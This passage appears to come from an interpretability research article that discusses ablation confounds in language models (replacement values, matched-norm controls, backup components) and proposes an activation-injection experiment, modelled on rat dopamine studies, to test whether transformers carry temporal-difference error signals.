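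*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares replacing activity with its average to averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible", which does not produce the vector for "mediocre". If one latent represents outcomes better than predicted and another represents worse ones, the average leaves both partly active, a combination that may never occur naturally. For a prediction error, a better replacement would be the activity recorded after a reward that the model fully expected.

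Replacing activity with an average is not always less disruptive than zeroing it, either. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that zeroing gave more stable results in reward models, which score other models' answers. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a few "keystone neurons" whose removal ruins a language model. Replacing their activity with its average from code-writing prompts reduced scores on all four benchmarks to zero. A few units can therefore be vital to almost everything a model does, so a collapse after ablation is little evidence of what those units represent. The value neurons seem more specialised, because zeroing them in layer 2 barely affected factual recall.

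Where an ablation is applied can matter as much as the value that replaces the original. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of removing each of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small. One zeroed a head's output before the model mixed it with the output of the other heads, and the other zeroed numbers after the mixing. The effects of the two methods were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057. Zeroing a coordinate of the residual stream resembles the second method, because every earlier layer may have added to that coordinate.

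### Controls of equal size

A control ablation should also change the model's vectors by as much as the ablation of interest does. Suppose the 36 value neurons in a layer together have a length of 12, while 36 random coordinates have a length of 3. The length of a random set grows with the square root of its size, so an equal change would take about 576 random coordinates. Xu and colleagues matched their random control to the value neurons by number of coordinates, which does not ensure an equal change.

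*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) shows how to build a matched control for an ablation. The researchers add random features one at a time until their combined contribution to the residual stream has about the same norm as that of the features under test. The norms have to match at the tokens where the ablation acts. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) matched its control features on activity averaged over longer stretches of input, and at single tokens they carried less activation than the features under test.

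*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an experiment on transformers trained on a nested-bracket task. Removing the direction that a probe had identified cut accuracy by about 64%, while controls matched for energy (the squared length of the change) had almost no effect. Even so, the paper's subtitle cautions that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". The same information may survive in other directions, and one way to check is to train a new probe on the altered vectors.

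Later layers can also compensate. When Demircan and colleagues zeroed a latent that correlated with the TD error in the graph task, other such latents appeared a few blocks later. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested methods for finding such backups in GPT-2 small. Ablating components one at a time identified the backups poorly, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.75 depending on the replacement value. A conditional ranking, designed to reveal components that take over when another fails, reached 0.94 to 0.97. If zeroing a suspected error signal has no effect on learning, researchers should therefore look for backups before concluding that the model does not need the signal.

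Xu and colleagues tested only one of these confounds directly. They always set coordinates to zero, and did not try averages or controls matched for length. They did check whether the damage came from parts of the network already known to be unusually large or influential. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they zeroed each of these parts in layer 2.

| What they zeroed | MATH500 | GSM8K (school maths) | ARC (science questions) |
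|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activations, a few coordinates with enormous values | +0.8 | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| Super weights, single weights on which a model depends heavily | −0.6 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Rogue dimensions, coordinates that dominate comparisons between vectors | −9.4 | −11.4 | −2.4 |
| Attention sinks, which draw a large share of attention | −2.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Value neurons | −38.2 | −40.2 | −16.0 |

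Large values alone therefore do not explain the damage in that layer. But zeroing the value neurons did the least harm in layer 2, and Xu and colleagues do not report these controls for the other layers. They call their intervention experiments preliminary and list two confounds for future work, large activation magnitudes and the stability of the probe across different sample answers. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, which they say improved their understanding of the results.

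### An unblocking experiment in a prompt

Steinberg and colleagues made rats learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored, by adding a dopamine burst to a reward the rats already expected. Researchers could try the same thing in a transformer by changing its vectors as it processes a prompt, to create a false prediction error without changing the text.

The prompt is a log in which each line has one or two cue words followed by a number of points. In the first part, "copper" is always followed by 10 points and "tin" by 0. Other cues are followed by anything from −10 to 20, so predicting 10 for every line would often be wrong. In the second part, "copper maple" and "tin birch" each appear several times, in mixed order, and are always followed by 10 points. The last line has only "maple" or "birch" and stops before the points.

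Researchers then calculate the model's prediction by averaging the possible numbers, weighted by the probability it gives each one. For example, 20% for 10 points and 80% for 0 gives a prediction of 2. Researchers should change the words' roles from prompt to prompt so that their ordinary meanings cancel out.

Before intervening, the researchers need a candidate error unit that has passed tests of timing and sign on other prompts. To measure its response to an error of +4, they compare its activity at "10 points" after two cues, one that has always brought 6 points and one that has always brought 10. The printed number is the same in both cases, so it cannot account for any difference in activity.

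On every "copper maple" line, they add this difference to the unit at the token that announces the points and leave every other token unchanged, including the whole last line. In a second version, they subtract the same amount. In a third, they leave the "copper maple" lines unchanged and cancel the error on the "tin birch" lines by setting the unit to its level after a fully expected reward.

A TD learner that goes through the log once should have learned by the second part that copper is worth 10, so the natural error on "copper maple" is zero and maple stays at 0. With +4 added to the error each time, both cues should gain value until their sum reaches 14, where the natural error of −4 cancels the added +4. The cues share the gain equally, so copper should end at 12 and maple at 2.

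A transformer might also go over the whole log once per layer, like the linear-attention network Wang and colleagues constructed. The lines with copper alone would then keep pulling copper's value back to 10, and maple's would end up at 4. The table compares both kinds of TD learner with three alternatives.

| Mechanism | Maple, no change | Maple, +4 added | Maple, −4 added | Birch, no change | Birch, error cancelled |
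|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning, one pass | 0 | 2 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| TD learning, many passes | 0 | 4 | −4 | 10 | 0 |
| Averaging the points that followed each cue | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Working out each cue's contribution from the printed points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The signal sets the learning rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If the model shows blocking on the unchanged log, it is not simply averaging, but it could be working out each cue's contribution rather than using TD learning. Cancelling the error on the "tin birch" lines distinguishes TD learning from that explanation, but not from a signal that sets the learning rate, because a rate of zero also prevents learning. Adding the false error on the "copper maple" lines distinguishes TD learning from a learning-rate signal, because the natural error there is zero and stays zero when multiplied by a higher rate.

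Adding and subtracting the same amount also helps distinguish a unit that signals a signed error from one that signals unsigned surprise or only disturbs the model when changed. Changing either of the other two might shift the prediction for maple, but there is no reason for the shift to reverse with the sign of the change. If the unit does signal a signed error, doubling the false error should also double the false value.

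The change could produce the same numbers as TD learning if it altered the reward the model registers, so that the model processes the line as if the text read 14 points. To check, the researchers can end some copies of the log by asking how many points the last "copper maple" line brought. If the model answers 10 and still overvalues maple, a misread reward is an unlikely explanation.

Sharpe and colleagues' results in rats suggest a further check, because the false error might link maple to its outcome without giving it value. An experimenter could make the reward coins on the "copper maple" lines and shells elsewhere, then add a line before the test stating that coins are now worthless. The model would then choose between maple and a new word. If it still preferred maple, that would count as evidence of a stored value, because a preference based only on the link to coins should disappear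 at once.

As further controls, researchers could add a change of equal length in a random direction, or add the false error one line late. If the unit drives learning about the cues on the current line, neither control should increase learning about maple.

The trained networks of Wang and colleagues would be a good place to try the method first, because researchers know which number in those networks holds each error. Adding 4 to that number at any layer affects later layers in the same way as a reward 4 points larger. If the researchers have set up the experiment correctly, the false value has to appear in these networks. Without that check, a missing false value in Llama would be hard to interpret.
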